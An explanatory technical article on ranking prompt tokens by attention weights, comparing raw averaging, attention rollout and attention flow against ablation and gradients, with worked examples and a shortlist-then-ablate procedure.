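# Using attention weights to pick candidate prompt tokens, and why attention weights are unreliable as explanations

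## What does an attention weight measure, and what does it mean for a prompt token to matter?

A language model is a computer program that takes a text, the prompt, and computes how probable each possible continuation is. People often want to know which words of the prompt produced a given answer, for example to trace a mistake or to check the answer against its source document. Most current models contain a component called attention, which computes numerical weights over the earlier words each time the model processes a new one. Researchers and engineers combine these weights into a ranking of the prompt's words, then test whether the top-ranked words influence the output. How far to trust the ranking, either as a first filter or as an explanation, depends on what the weights measure.

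### Tokens, layers and heads

Language models process text as tokens. The vocabulary in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) includes common words, parts of words such as "ing", punctuation marks and the space between words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the next-token probabilities for each of its tokens.

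The standard design for such models is the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation. Each token enters as a vector (a list of numbers), and the vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers: GPT-3, for example, has 96. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, while a feed-forward network works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector that was already there:

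$$x_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l-1)} + \text{Attention}_i^{(l)} + \text{FeedForward}_i^{(l)}$$

This addition is the residual connection, and the running sum at a position is its residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Attention many layers later can therefore still use it. This property is central to the mechanisms described in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025).

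The attention part of a layer has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. In models that generate text, a causal mask in every head lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions.

### One head, worked through

Within a head, three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

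The query at position *i* and the key at position *j* give a score. It is their dot product, divided by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in each. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the head uses those numbers to average the value vectors:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

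The number $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The head then uses one more matrix to convert $o_i$ back to the full width of the residual stream, and adds the result to the stream at position *i*.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat", with one token per word, and we want to compute the head's output at "sat", where the query is (2, 1, 0, 1). Queries and keys have four entries, so the divisor is √4 = 2. The value vectors have only two entries to keep the arithmetic short. All the numbers are invented.

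| Token | Key | Query · key | Score | e^score | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (10, 0) | (0.900, 0) |
| cat | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.665) |
| sat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (1, 1) | (0.245, 0.245) |

The head's output is the sum of the last column, (1.145, 0.910). "Cat" gets two thirds of the weight, but "The", with nine percent, contributes the longest vector to the sum because its value vector is much larger. Adding "down" to the end of the text wouldn't change anything in the table, because the mask sets the score of a later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. At the first position, "The" is the only token the mask leaves available, so its weight there is 1 regardless of its meaning.

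### What the weight is a share of

An attention weight is the fraction that one head, in one layer, at one position, gives to the value vector from another position (or from its own). The value vectors are not used to compute it. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from is completely separable from what information it takes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) uses the usual names for these two parts, the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit. Only the query-key circuit determines the attention weight.

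A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 attention weights for every pair of positions. Getting a single score for each prompt token requires choosing a way to combine these weights, such as attention rollout or attention flow.

In the first layer, the vector at position 5 represents little besides token 5, but each layer of attention mixes in information from other positions. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated how much of the vector at each position came from the original token in BERT, an early model without a causal mask. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The original token was still the largest single contributor at about 70% of positions in the last two layers, so "attention to token 5" is a tolerable shorthand. But Brunner and colleagues object to methods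 that add up the attention to a position over many layers, since the position may hold a different mixture in each.

Newer models show something similar. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a decoder to rebuild the preceding text from the vectors at a single position. In the OPT, Phi and Llama families, this worked best at punctuation marks and determiners such as "the", and nouns were among the worst. A head that puts a lot of weight on a comma may therefore be collecting information from the clause before it. They also deleted stopwords and punctuation from the prompts, and the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on a long-text reasoning test fell from 38.8% to 30.7%. This is weaker evidence, since some of the fall could come from the remaining text being garbled.

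This mixing has limits, though, and a position can carry a lot of information about its neighbours without carrying a copy of them. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) blocked attention from the output position to the tokens of an entity's name, then checked whether the model could recover the name from surrounding tokens that had attended to it. The model generally could not, except from descriptions that were true of the entity and closely associated with it.

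### Influence, and how to measure it

Whether a token matters for the answer is a separate question, and the usual definition goes through removal. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, count tokens as influential if removing them would substantially affect what the model generates. Removing, replacing or hiding part of the input to measure such an effect is called ablation. Write *X* for the prompt, *Y* for the output the model gave, and $X_{\setminus i}$ for the prompt without token *i*. The influence of the token is then the drop in log-probability:

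$$\Delta_i = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X_{\setminus i})$$

Here the model only computes how probable the original answer would be given the shortened prompt, without writing a new answer.

In another invented example, the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80. If deleting "France" cuts that to 0.02, the drop in log probability is log(0.80/0.02), or about 3.7. If deleting "The" cuts it to 0.78, the drop is about 0.03. A negative drop would mean that the token had made the output less likely. Logarithms are useful for long answers, which have very small probabilities. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.00003, so the plain drop would be tiny whichever token was deleted. A log drop of 3.7 means the output became about forty times less likely, whatever its original probability.

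Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, describes running the model once on the full prompt, then once more for each token with that token missing. This measures each token's effect directly, but two things complicate it.

Tokens can be redundant. If the prompt mentions France twice, deleting either mention alone may do nothing, while deleting both ruins the answer. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, suspected similar redundancy in their text classifiers, since a question about sport may signal its topic in several sentences, any one of which is enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore use the top-*k* drop, which measures the effect of removing the *k* highest-ranked pieces together.

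A token's measured influence is also always relative to what replaces it. Deleting "France" from "The capital of France is" leaves "The capital of is", a string that is rare in training data. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lists such unrealistic inputs among the weaknesses of ablation. Replacing "France" with "Italy" keeps the sentence fluent but measures the difference between France and Italy, which isn't quite the same quantity.

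Gradients offer a cheaper estimate. The gradient for a token is the slope of the output's score, here its log-probability, with respect to the numbers in the token's input vector. It shows how fast the output would change if those numbers moved slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the slopes for every token at once, where ablation needs a run for each. Two common ways of boiling the slopes down to one number per token are the length of the gradient vector and its dot product with the input vector:

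$$\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log p(Y \mid X) \rVert \qquad \text{or} \qquad \nabla_{x_i} \log p(Y \mid X) \cdot x_i$$

Either one is an attribution score, a number that estimates a token's influence on a given output. The estimate can be badly wrong because the gradient measures the effect of a slight change, and deleting a token is a large one. If the model already gives "Paris" a probability near 1, small changes to the vector for "France" barely affect the output, so the gradient is close to zero, even though deleting "France" would ruin the answer. This is called saturation. Integrated gradients reduces it by averaging gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, but it requires many more passes through the model.

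Attention weights require less extra computation than either, since the model already computes them while generating. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore treat them as a heuristic for influence, whose value depends on how well it predicts the effects of ablations.

### Reading, influencing, explaining

Vaswani and colleagues suggested in 2017 that attention "could yield more interpretable models". Serrano and Smith later spelled out the assumption behind most uses of attention for interpretation, which is that if one item gets more attention than another, it was more important to the output. That assumption conflates three claims: that a head read from a position, that a token influenced the output, and that the token explains the output.

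An experiment by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, pulls them apart. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". Some heads at the second "Aunt" had read from the earlier "Sally", and the weights are enough to establish that. To say that "Sally" influenced the output is to say something about a different prompt, one without the name, and no weight from the original run can settle it. (Few people would bet against it in this case. But it takes an ablation to know.)

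Kamath and colleagues reject "it attended to the 'Sally' token" as a useful explanation because it leaves open why the heads attended to that token rather than another. They broke the attention scores down into contributions from features, which are directions in the model's vectors that stand for recognisable concepts. Part of the score came from a feature on "Sally" for names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed this feature in the scores of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. The result of this intervention comes much closer to an explanation.

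*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would indicate a correct answer, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model works. Conversely, if commas do store the gist of a clause, highlighting a comma could be faithful but look absurd.

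Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement cannot test faithfulness. A map of highlighted tokens is a claim about the model, and the way to check it is to erase tokens. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the two standard checks: removing the highlighted tokens should lower the model's confidence in its output, and keeping only those tokens should preserve the output. Sun adds that such checks may capture only one kind of dependence between explanation and prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a counterexample. For attention, the useful question is therefore how faithful it is for a given model and task.

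A prompt token that ranks high on attention is only a candidate for testing until someone shows that it matters. The shortlist of candidates to test will include some false positives, such as attention sinks, which receive much attention whatever their content. A candidate becomes a finding when ablating it lowers the log-probability of the output clearly more than ablating other tokens does, or when replacing it changes the output in the predicted way. Bau Lab's example is to change "France" to "Italy" and verify that the answer becomes "Rome". Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance. A shortlist can tolerate a fair amount of that noise because the ablation that follows removes the false positives, whereas an explanation has no later step to correct it.

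## How are attention weights from many layers and heads combined into one score per token?

The simplest way to get one score per token would be to read the weights off a single head, but heads do different jobs. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, cite research that found heads specialised for particular tasks and others that gather context. Following "the same" head up through the layers doesn't solve this. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, point out that the model merges the outputs of all heads at the end of each layer. A head in layer 12 therefore works on what every head in layer 11 produced, and its job may have nothing to do with that of the head with the same number below it. (In practice, they add, heads tend to keep their jobs from layer to layer, and they got readable results from single heads.)

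A single layer is not enough either, because information from different tokens mixes across layers, as Brunner and colleagues measured in BERT. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) plotted the weights of a small six-layer model and found them almost uniform above the third layer, which leaves little basis for ranking tokens by those weights. They suggest that the vectors at different positions may all carry similar information by then.

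The plain average ignores this mixing. Abnar and Zuidema introduced two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, to trace it back to the prompt.

### The plain average

Let $a^{(l,h)}_{tj}$ be the weight that head *h* in layer *l* gives to prompt token *j* at position *t*. With *L* layers, *H* heads and a set *Y* of output tokens, the averaged score of token *j* is

$$\bar a_j = \frac{1}{L\,H\,|Y|} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{t \in Y} a^{(l,h)}_{tj}$$

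*AttnTrace* (2025), a paper on tracing malicious text in a prompt, defines a token's overall contribution to the response this way. The weights come from one run of the model over the prompt followed by the response. A model predicts each token at the position before it, so the attention that produced the first output token is at the last position of the prompt, which this sum leaves out. For a one-word answer, the sum should instead run over the positions where the model predicts the answer's tokens.

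The same formula works for longer units. *AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find which sentences of a model's reasoning belong to which part of its final answer, such as the predicted weight of a product. For each part, it averages the attention from that part's tokens to the tokens of each sentence. Dividing by the number of tokens in the sentence keeps long sentences from scoring higher just because of their length.

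Averaging weights all heads equally, which can obscure the one head that matters. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, an even share of the attention is 0.001 per token. If one head out of 1,024 puts all its attention on a single name and the others treat the name like any other token, the name scores about 0.002. A comma that gets 0.01 from each of the other heads scores about five times as much. One remedy is to weight the heads unequally. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) weights each head by how strongly it attends to the video, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the weights from ablations.

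Summing the weights takes little compute because each weight is added only once, but obtaining them can take more. Fast implementations of attention such as FlashAttention don't output the full table of weights, so Li and colleagues had to run the model an extra time to extract them. This took about 20 seconds per training step, or 13% of the total time.

### Attention rollout

Rollout estimates how much of each prompt token has reached a given position by the last layer. Its starting point is the residual connection. If we ignore the feed-forward networks and whatever the heads do to the content they copy, a layer simply adds to each vector a weighted average of the vectors it can see:

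$$X^{(l)} = X^{(l-1)} + A^{(l)} X^{(l-1)} = \left(I + A^{(l)}\right) X^{(l-1)}$$

Here $A^{(l)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer *l*, averaged over heads, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was. Each row of $I + A^{(l)}$ sums to 2. Halving the matrix turns its rows back into shares:

$$\hat A^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I$$

The entry $\hat A^{(l)}_{ij}$ stands for the share of the new vector at position *i* that came from the old vector at position *j*. Using 0.5 assumes that attention and the residual stream contribute equally in every layer.

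With two layers, token *j* can reach position *i* through any position *k* in between. The amount that takes one such path is the product of the shares along it, and the total is the sum over all paths:

$$R_{ij} = \sum_k \hat A^{(2)}_{ik}\, \hat A^{(1)}_{kj}$$

This is matrix multiplication, so for *L* layers the rollout matrix is

$$R = \hat A^{(L)} \hat A^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

Each row of *R* holds the scores of all tokens for one output position, and these scores sum to 1. Abnar and Zuidema give a time complexity on the order of $d \cdot n^2$ for *d* layers and *n* tokens. This applies to a single output position, which needs one vector-matrix multiplication per layer. Computing the scores for every position takes on the order of $d \cdot n^3$ operations with ordinary matrix multiplication.

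### Attention flow

Attention flow replaces shares with pipes. Picture one node for every position at every level of the model, with a pipe from each node to the nodes below it that it can draw on. The capacity of a pipe is the corresponding entry of $\hat A^{(l)}$. The score of token *j* is the largest amount of water that can run from the output position at the top to token *j* at the bottom:

$$F_{ij} = \max_f \sum_k f(k \to j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le f(e) \le c(e) \text{ for every pipe } e$$

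with inflow equal to outflow at every node in between. On a single path through pipes of 0.5 and 0.4, the flow is 0.4, the smaller of the two, whereas rollout gives their product, 0.2. Adding up the paths doesn't work here because two paths may share a pipe and together exceed its capacity. That is why the method needs a maximum-flow algorithm, a standard tool from graph theory.

Abnar and Zuidema give the running time of attention flow as order $d^2 \cdot n^4$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, the square of the figure for rollout. With 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is about $10^{15}$ steps, compared with $3 \times 10^7$ for rollout. Metzger and colleagues suggest shrinking the network by skipping or merging layers and by grouping tokens. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) say that running time on long inputs is the main limitation of their extended version,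 and that such optimisation problems generally don't run in parallel.

### One example, three rankings

Take three tokens, two layers and one head that spreads its attention evenly over every token the causal mask allows. Both layers then have the same matrices:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \hat A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 3/4 & 0 \\ 1/6 & 1/6 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

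We want the scores for the last position. The plain average is just the last row of *A*, one third for each token.

For rollout, we multiply the last row of $\hat A$ by the whole matrix:

- Token 1: (1/6 × 1) + (1/6 × 1/4) + (2/3 × 1/6) = 23/72
- Token 2: (1/6 × 3/4) + (2/3 × 1/6) = 17/72
- Token 3: 2/3 × 2/3 = 32/72

For flow, the last position has pipes of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 to positions 1, 2 and 3 in the middle. The narrower pipe on each route sets the limit, and in this small network no two routes to the same token share a pipe:

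- Token 1: 1/6 through each of the three middle positions, or 1/2
- Token 2: 1/6 through each of positions 2 and 3, or 1/3
- Token 3: 2/3 through position 3

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Flow | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.50 |

Rollout and flow both rank token 1 above token 2, although the last position gave the two equal weight in both layers. Position 2 had already attended to token 1 in the first layer, so whatever the last position takes from position 2 includes some of token 1. Token 2 gets no similar boost through position 1, because the mask prevents position 1 from attending to token 2. Token 3 scores well because the residual term keeps much of each token at its own position, and neither effect depends on what the tokens mean.

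### What Abnar and Zuidema found

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a transformer they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. The model had 6 layers, 8 heads per layer and no causal mask, and it was right 96% of the time. The important word in this task is fairly obvious. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, it is "key". To measure each token's influence, they replaced it with a placeholder for unknown words and recorded how the probability of the correct answer changed. They ranked the tokens by this change and compared the ranking with the attention rankings for a special summary token, whose final vector fed the classifier. The table gives the average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

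| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Summaries of this experiment usually cite the last column, where raw attention scored 0.29, rollout 0.71 and flow 0.70. But raw attention in the first layer scored 0.69, nearly as high, without any post-processing. No mixing has happened before that layer, so there is nothing for rollout or flow to correct. The results also varied a lot between sentences, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.27 even for the best scores.

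The advantage nearly vanished on another model. For a version of DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, Abnar and Zuidema compared the last-layer rankings with gradients on 100 examples. The correlation was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Gradients only estimate influence, so their errors may explain part of the disagreement. Still, the same comparison on the verb task gave 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61.

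Azarkhalili and Libbrecht later ran an ablation test on text classifiers for five datasets. They masked the top-ranked 10% of tokens, then 20% and so on up to 90%, and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted label. Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets. On Yelp reviews, the average drop was 0.26 for rollout and 0.38 for raw attention. Their version of flow did better than raw attention on four of the five, mostly by small margins. Rollout's success on the verb task therefore looks specific to that small model or that task.

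### Flow scores as Shapley values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, offered a theoretical argument for preferring flow. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. One goes through every order in which the *n* players could join the group, notes how much each adds to the payoff on joining, and takes the average:

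$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders } r} \left[ v(P_i^r \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^r) \right]$$

Here *v* is the payoff of a group and $P_i^r$ is the set of players who come before *i* in order *r*. A player who never adds anything gets nothing, and two players who always add the same amount get equal shares. Both guarantees are desirable for an attribution score.

In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof, the players are the tokens in one layer, and a group's payoff is the total flow through its members. They run the maximum-flow algorithm once on the whole network and record the flow out of each token. Tokens in the same layer are not connected to each other, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that blocking one token lowers the total flow by that token's outflow and leaves the other tokens' outflows unchanged. Each token therefore adds the same amount to the payoff regardless of the order in which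 tokens join the group, and that amount is its Shapley value.

Metzger and colleagues object that tokens may have to share capacity further along. Suppose two tokens each have a pipe with capacity 0.5 into the same node, and only one pipe, also with capacity 0.5, leads out of it. Either token alone can send 0.5, and both together can still send only 0.5, so the amount one token adds depends on whether the other is already in the group.

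Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found another gap. A network can have many maximum flows, and the worked example does too. Only 1 unit in total can leave the last position, although the separate scores add up to 1.5. If we compute one joint flow to all three tokens, token 2 can receive anything from 0 to 0.33 without changing the total. The outflow in the 2021 proof therefore depends on which maximum flow the algorithm returns.

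Both problems can be fixed. Metzger and colleagues compute a separate maximum flow for each token, as in the example, while Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty term to the optimisation so that it has only one solution. But both fixes define the payoff of a group as the sum of its members' scores, and any list of numbers is a set of Shapley values for a payoff defined that way. Metzger and colleagues themselves call the correspondence trivial. Even raw attention weights would count as Shapley values under such a definition. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had ruled them out by assuming that the attention paid to an absent token goes to the others.

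More importantly, these Shapley values divide up the flow through the attention graph, not the model's output. A token with a large value carries much of the flow, but removing it may or may not change the answer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the total flow doesn't reflect whether the prediction is correct, although they think it reflects the model's confidence. Computing Shapley values for the output itself would require running the model on many different subsets of the prompt, which is the computation that using attention was supposed to avoid.

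### What repeated multiplication does to rollout

Abnar and Zuidema warned against applying rollout and flow unchanged to decoders, which generate text using a causal mask. The mask directs more attention to the beginning of the input, so both methods will give early tokens higher scores. Abnar and Zuidema advised normalising for the number of tokens each position can attend to. Metzger and colleagues similarly correct flow so that every token gets the same score when all connections have equal capacity.

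More layers make the bias in rollout much worse. If the worked example had 12 layers instead of two, with the same even attention in each, the rollout scores for the last position would be 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01. Each multiplication replaces every row with an average of the previous result's rows, so the rows become more alike each time.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measured this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is the largest difference between any two rows:

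$$\kappa(R) = \frac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

The coefficient is 1 if two rows have no overlap and 0 if all rows are identical. At 0, rollout ranks the tokens the same way for every output position, so it can't show which tokens are behind one word of an answer rather than another. Biccari and colleagues trained transformers without a causal mask to predict people's age from 72 blood measurements and similar variables. The coefficient was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. Prediction accuracy barely changed with depth, so the deeper models still had the information that rollout no longer showed.

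Much of this decline comes from the formula itself. If the rows within each attention matrix were identical, only the residual term would make the rows of the rollout differ, and the coefficient would halve with every layer. That gives 0.125 after 3 layers and 0.00000095 after 20, not far from the measured values. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) gives an extreme case in which the residual term preserves none of the difference between rows. If two tokens attend only to each other, their attention rows have nothing in common, but averaging the attention matrix with the identity makes both rows (0.5, 0.5), so one layer erases the difference. Rola found that trained language models rarely behave like this. In RoBERTa and DistilBERT, with special tokens excluded, the residual term preserved as much of the difference within each layer as it could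 for almost every input. The rows can still contract, because the product of many layers can lose far more of the difference than each layer does on its own.

In a decoder, there is only one profile to which the rows can converge. The first position can see nothing but itself, so its row is always (1, 0, 0, …), and every other row has to approach that. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) contains a proof that the context of every token converges exponentially towards the first token as layers are added. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the exact shape for even attention, which is roughly what a model has before training. Let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length. After *H* layers without a residual term, its score relative to an even share is

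$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!} \left( \ln \frac{1}{x} \right)^{H-1}$$

With two layers, a token 1% of the way into the prompt gets 4.6 times an even share, and a token in the middle gets 0.69 times. With six layers, the early token gets 17 times an even share and the middle token gets 0.001 times.

The beginning of the prompt does have extra influence in real models, so the bias is not purely an artefact. Chowdhury measured gradients in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model and found that the first and last tokens had far more effect on the final position than those in the middle. The pattern remained after training. But Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that rollout greatly exaggerates the first token's influence in language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They compared the average rollout score at each position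 with the average gradient there, and measured how far the scores would have to move, as a fraction of the prompt's length, to match the gradients. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and dataset, this distance was 0.62 with no residual term and 0.60 with the usual 0.5, so the residual term as Abnar and Zuidema defined it made almost no difference.

The culprit is the fixed 0.5. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced it with a share $\lambda_l$ for attention that they measured in each layer from the sizes of the vectors:

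$$\lambda_l = \frac{\lVert X^{(l)} \rVert + \lVert \text{Attention}^{(l)} \rVert - \lVert X^{(l-1)} \rVert}{2\,\lVert X^{(l)} \rVert} \qquad \hat A^{(l)} = (1-\lambda_l)\, I + \lambda_l A^{(l)}$$

If attention adds only a small vector to a large residual stream, $\lambda_l$ is small and the position mostly keeps what it had. This reduced the average distance to 0.09. They also proved that, under certain bounds on the model's weights, any fixed share above zero eventually moves the whole score to the first token. Under the same bounds, they showed that a model avoids this only if the shares shrink fast enough with depth for their sum to stay finite.

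This comparison is good evidence that rollout needs measured residual weights in a decoder, but weaker evidence that the corrected version picks the right tokens. It uses averages over 1,000 texts, so it tests whether rollout gets the effect of position right, not whether it finds the important word in a particular prompt. For the Qwen and SmolLM models, the matrices also included what the heads do to the value vectors, which ordinary rollout ignores. Without any correction, though, a rollout shortlist for a deep decoder will consist largely of tokens from the start of the prompt.

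### Which layers to include

The plain average avoids this contraction because it never multiplies layers together, but one still has to choose which layers to include. Dong and colleagues compared several choices in FlowTracer, a method for training models to reason. FlowTracer averages attention over heads and a range of layers, traces which tokens pass information from the question to the answer, and gives those tokens extra weight in training. (Despite the name, it multiplies weights along paths and doesn't compute a maximum flow.) On Qwen3-4B, they tried layers 0–15, 15–25 and 25–35, and all layers together. Using the middle layers led to the best results on mathematics problems after training. Dong and colleagues suspect that adding the early and late layers dilutes the signal with attention less related to the task.

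*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports the opposite for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Its method has the model judge a finished response and uses the model's attention to set how much each response token counts in training. The first and last layers worked better than the middle ones, and the last layer worked best. Rollout did worse than the last layer alone, possibly because it includes the middle layers. Li and colleagues average over every layer that computes full attention.

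The models and tasks differ, so these results needn't conflict. Tracing a chain of reasoning and judging a finished text may depend on different layers. Both comparisons measure how well a model does after training, which is at best indirect evidence about influence. Dong and colleagues did run an ablation on primary-school mathematics problems. Blocking attention to the 20% of tokens with the highest scores changed the answer in 45.9% of cases, against 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for the lowest-scoring ones. That supports their scores in general, but it doesn't compare layers. For a shortlist, a direct comparison would rank the prompt tokens with each range of layers, remove the top few from each ranking, and keep the range that lowers the log-probability of the answer the most.

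## Why shortlist prompt tokens by attention before testing them?

Shortlisting prompt tokens by attention saves compute over ablating everything. Unlike attention, ablation measures influence directly, so anyone with enough compute to do that would have little use for attention weights.

### What exhaustive testing costs

Testing each token in a 2,000-token prompt (about three pages) by deleting it takes 2,000 forward passes. The influence of redundant tokens may appear only when they are deleted together, and 2,000 tokens form about two million pairs. Testing *k* tokens individually and in every pair takes *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 passes, plus one for the full prompt.

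| Tokens tested | Single deletions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (whole prompt) | 2,000 | 1,999,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 40 | 40 | 780 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 |

At a tenth of a second per pass, deleting each token in the prompt in turn takes a little over three minutes, and deleting every pair takes 56 hours. With a shortlist of 20 tokens, both tests together take 21 seconds. The attention weights used to pick those 20 come from a pass the model makes anyway.

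Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, timed several attribution methods while Llama 3.1 8B summarised news articles of up to 3,936 tokens. The model produced 7.5 tokens per second without attribution, 5.7 with their own attention score, and 3.5 with a method that needs a backward pass. It produced 1.7 with a method that suppresses attention to one input token at a time, even though that average excludes the articles the method failed to finish.

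Shortlisting by attention saves less computation when the pieces of text being tested are larger. A 2,000-token prompt has perhaps 100 sentences, which is few enough to test by deleting each one in turn. Shortlisting saves the most when testing single words, when pairs matter, or when the prompt has tens of thousands of tokens.

### The two-stage procedure

Interpretability researchers already use a cheap filter followed by a real test for the parts of a model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, wanted to find the neurons behind a given output. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, far too many to test. They therefore rank them with a gradient estimate and test from the top down. For prompt tokens, with attention as the filter, the procedure is:

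1. Choose the part of the output to explain, such as one name or one number. A whole reply mixes the sources of many statements.
2. Run the model once over the prompt and the output, and combine the attention from the positions that predicted the chosen part into one score per prompt token.
3. Set aside attention sinks and template tokens, which mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends.
4. Keep the *k* tokens with the highest scores.
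5. Ablate each candidate alone, then some or all of the pairs, and record the drop in log-probability.
6. Ablate the same number of randomly chosen prompt tokens in the same way, and keep the candidates whose drop clearly exceeds theirs.

Without step 3, formatting tokens can take the place of content tokens on the shortlist. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) traces how a passage in the prompt affects a model's choice between answer options. The attention heads that mattered also attended to instructions and template tokens. At the end of each option, 22% of their attention went to the passage, and 39% of that share went to punctuation.

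But template tokens sometimes determine the output. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering or answer directly. The prompt for the direct mode differs only by four template tokens at the end, which form an empty block where the reasoning would go. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that deleting those four tokens from the 8B model's prompt removed 93% of the difference between its next-token predictions in the two modes. Testing the template tokens together is therefore safer than dropping them untested, and it takes only one extra pass.

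Step 5 tests pairs to catch redundancy. If deleting either of two mentions of France lowers the log-probability by 0.1 but deleting both lowers it by 3.5, the extra drop of 3.3 beyond the sum of the separate drops shows that each mention can substitute for the other. Neither mention would have survived step 6 on its own.

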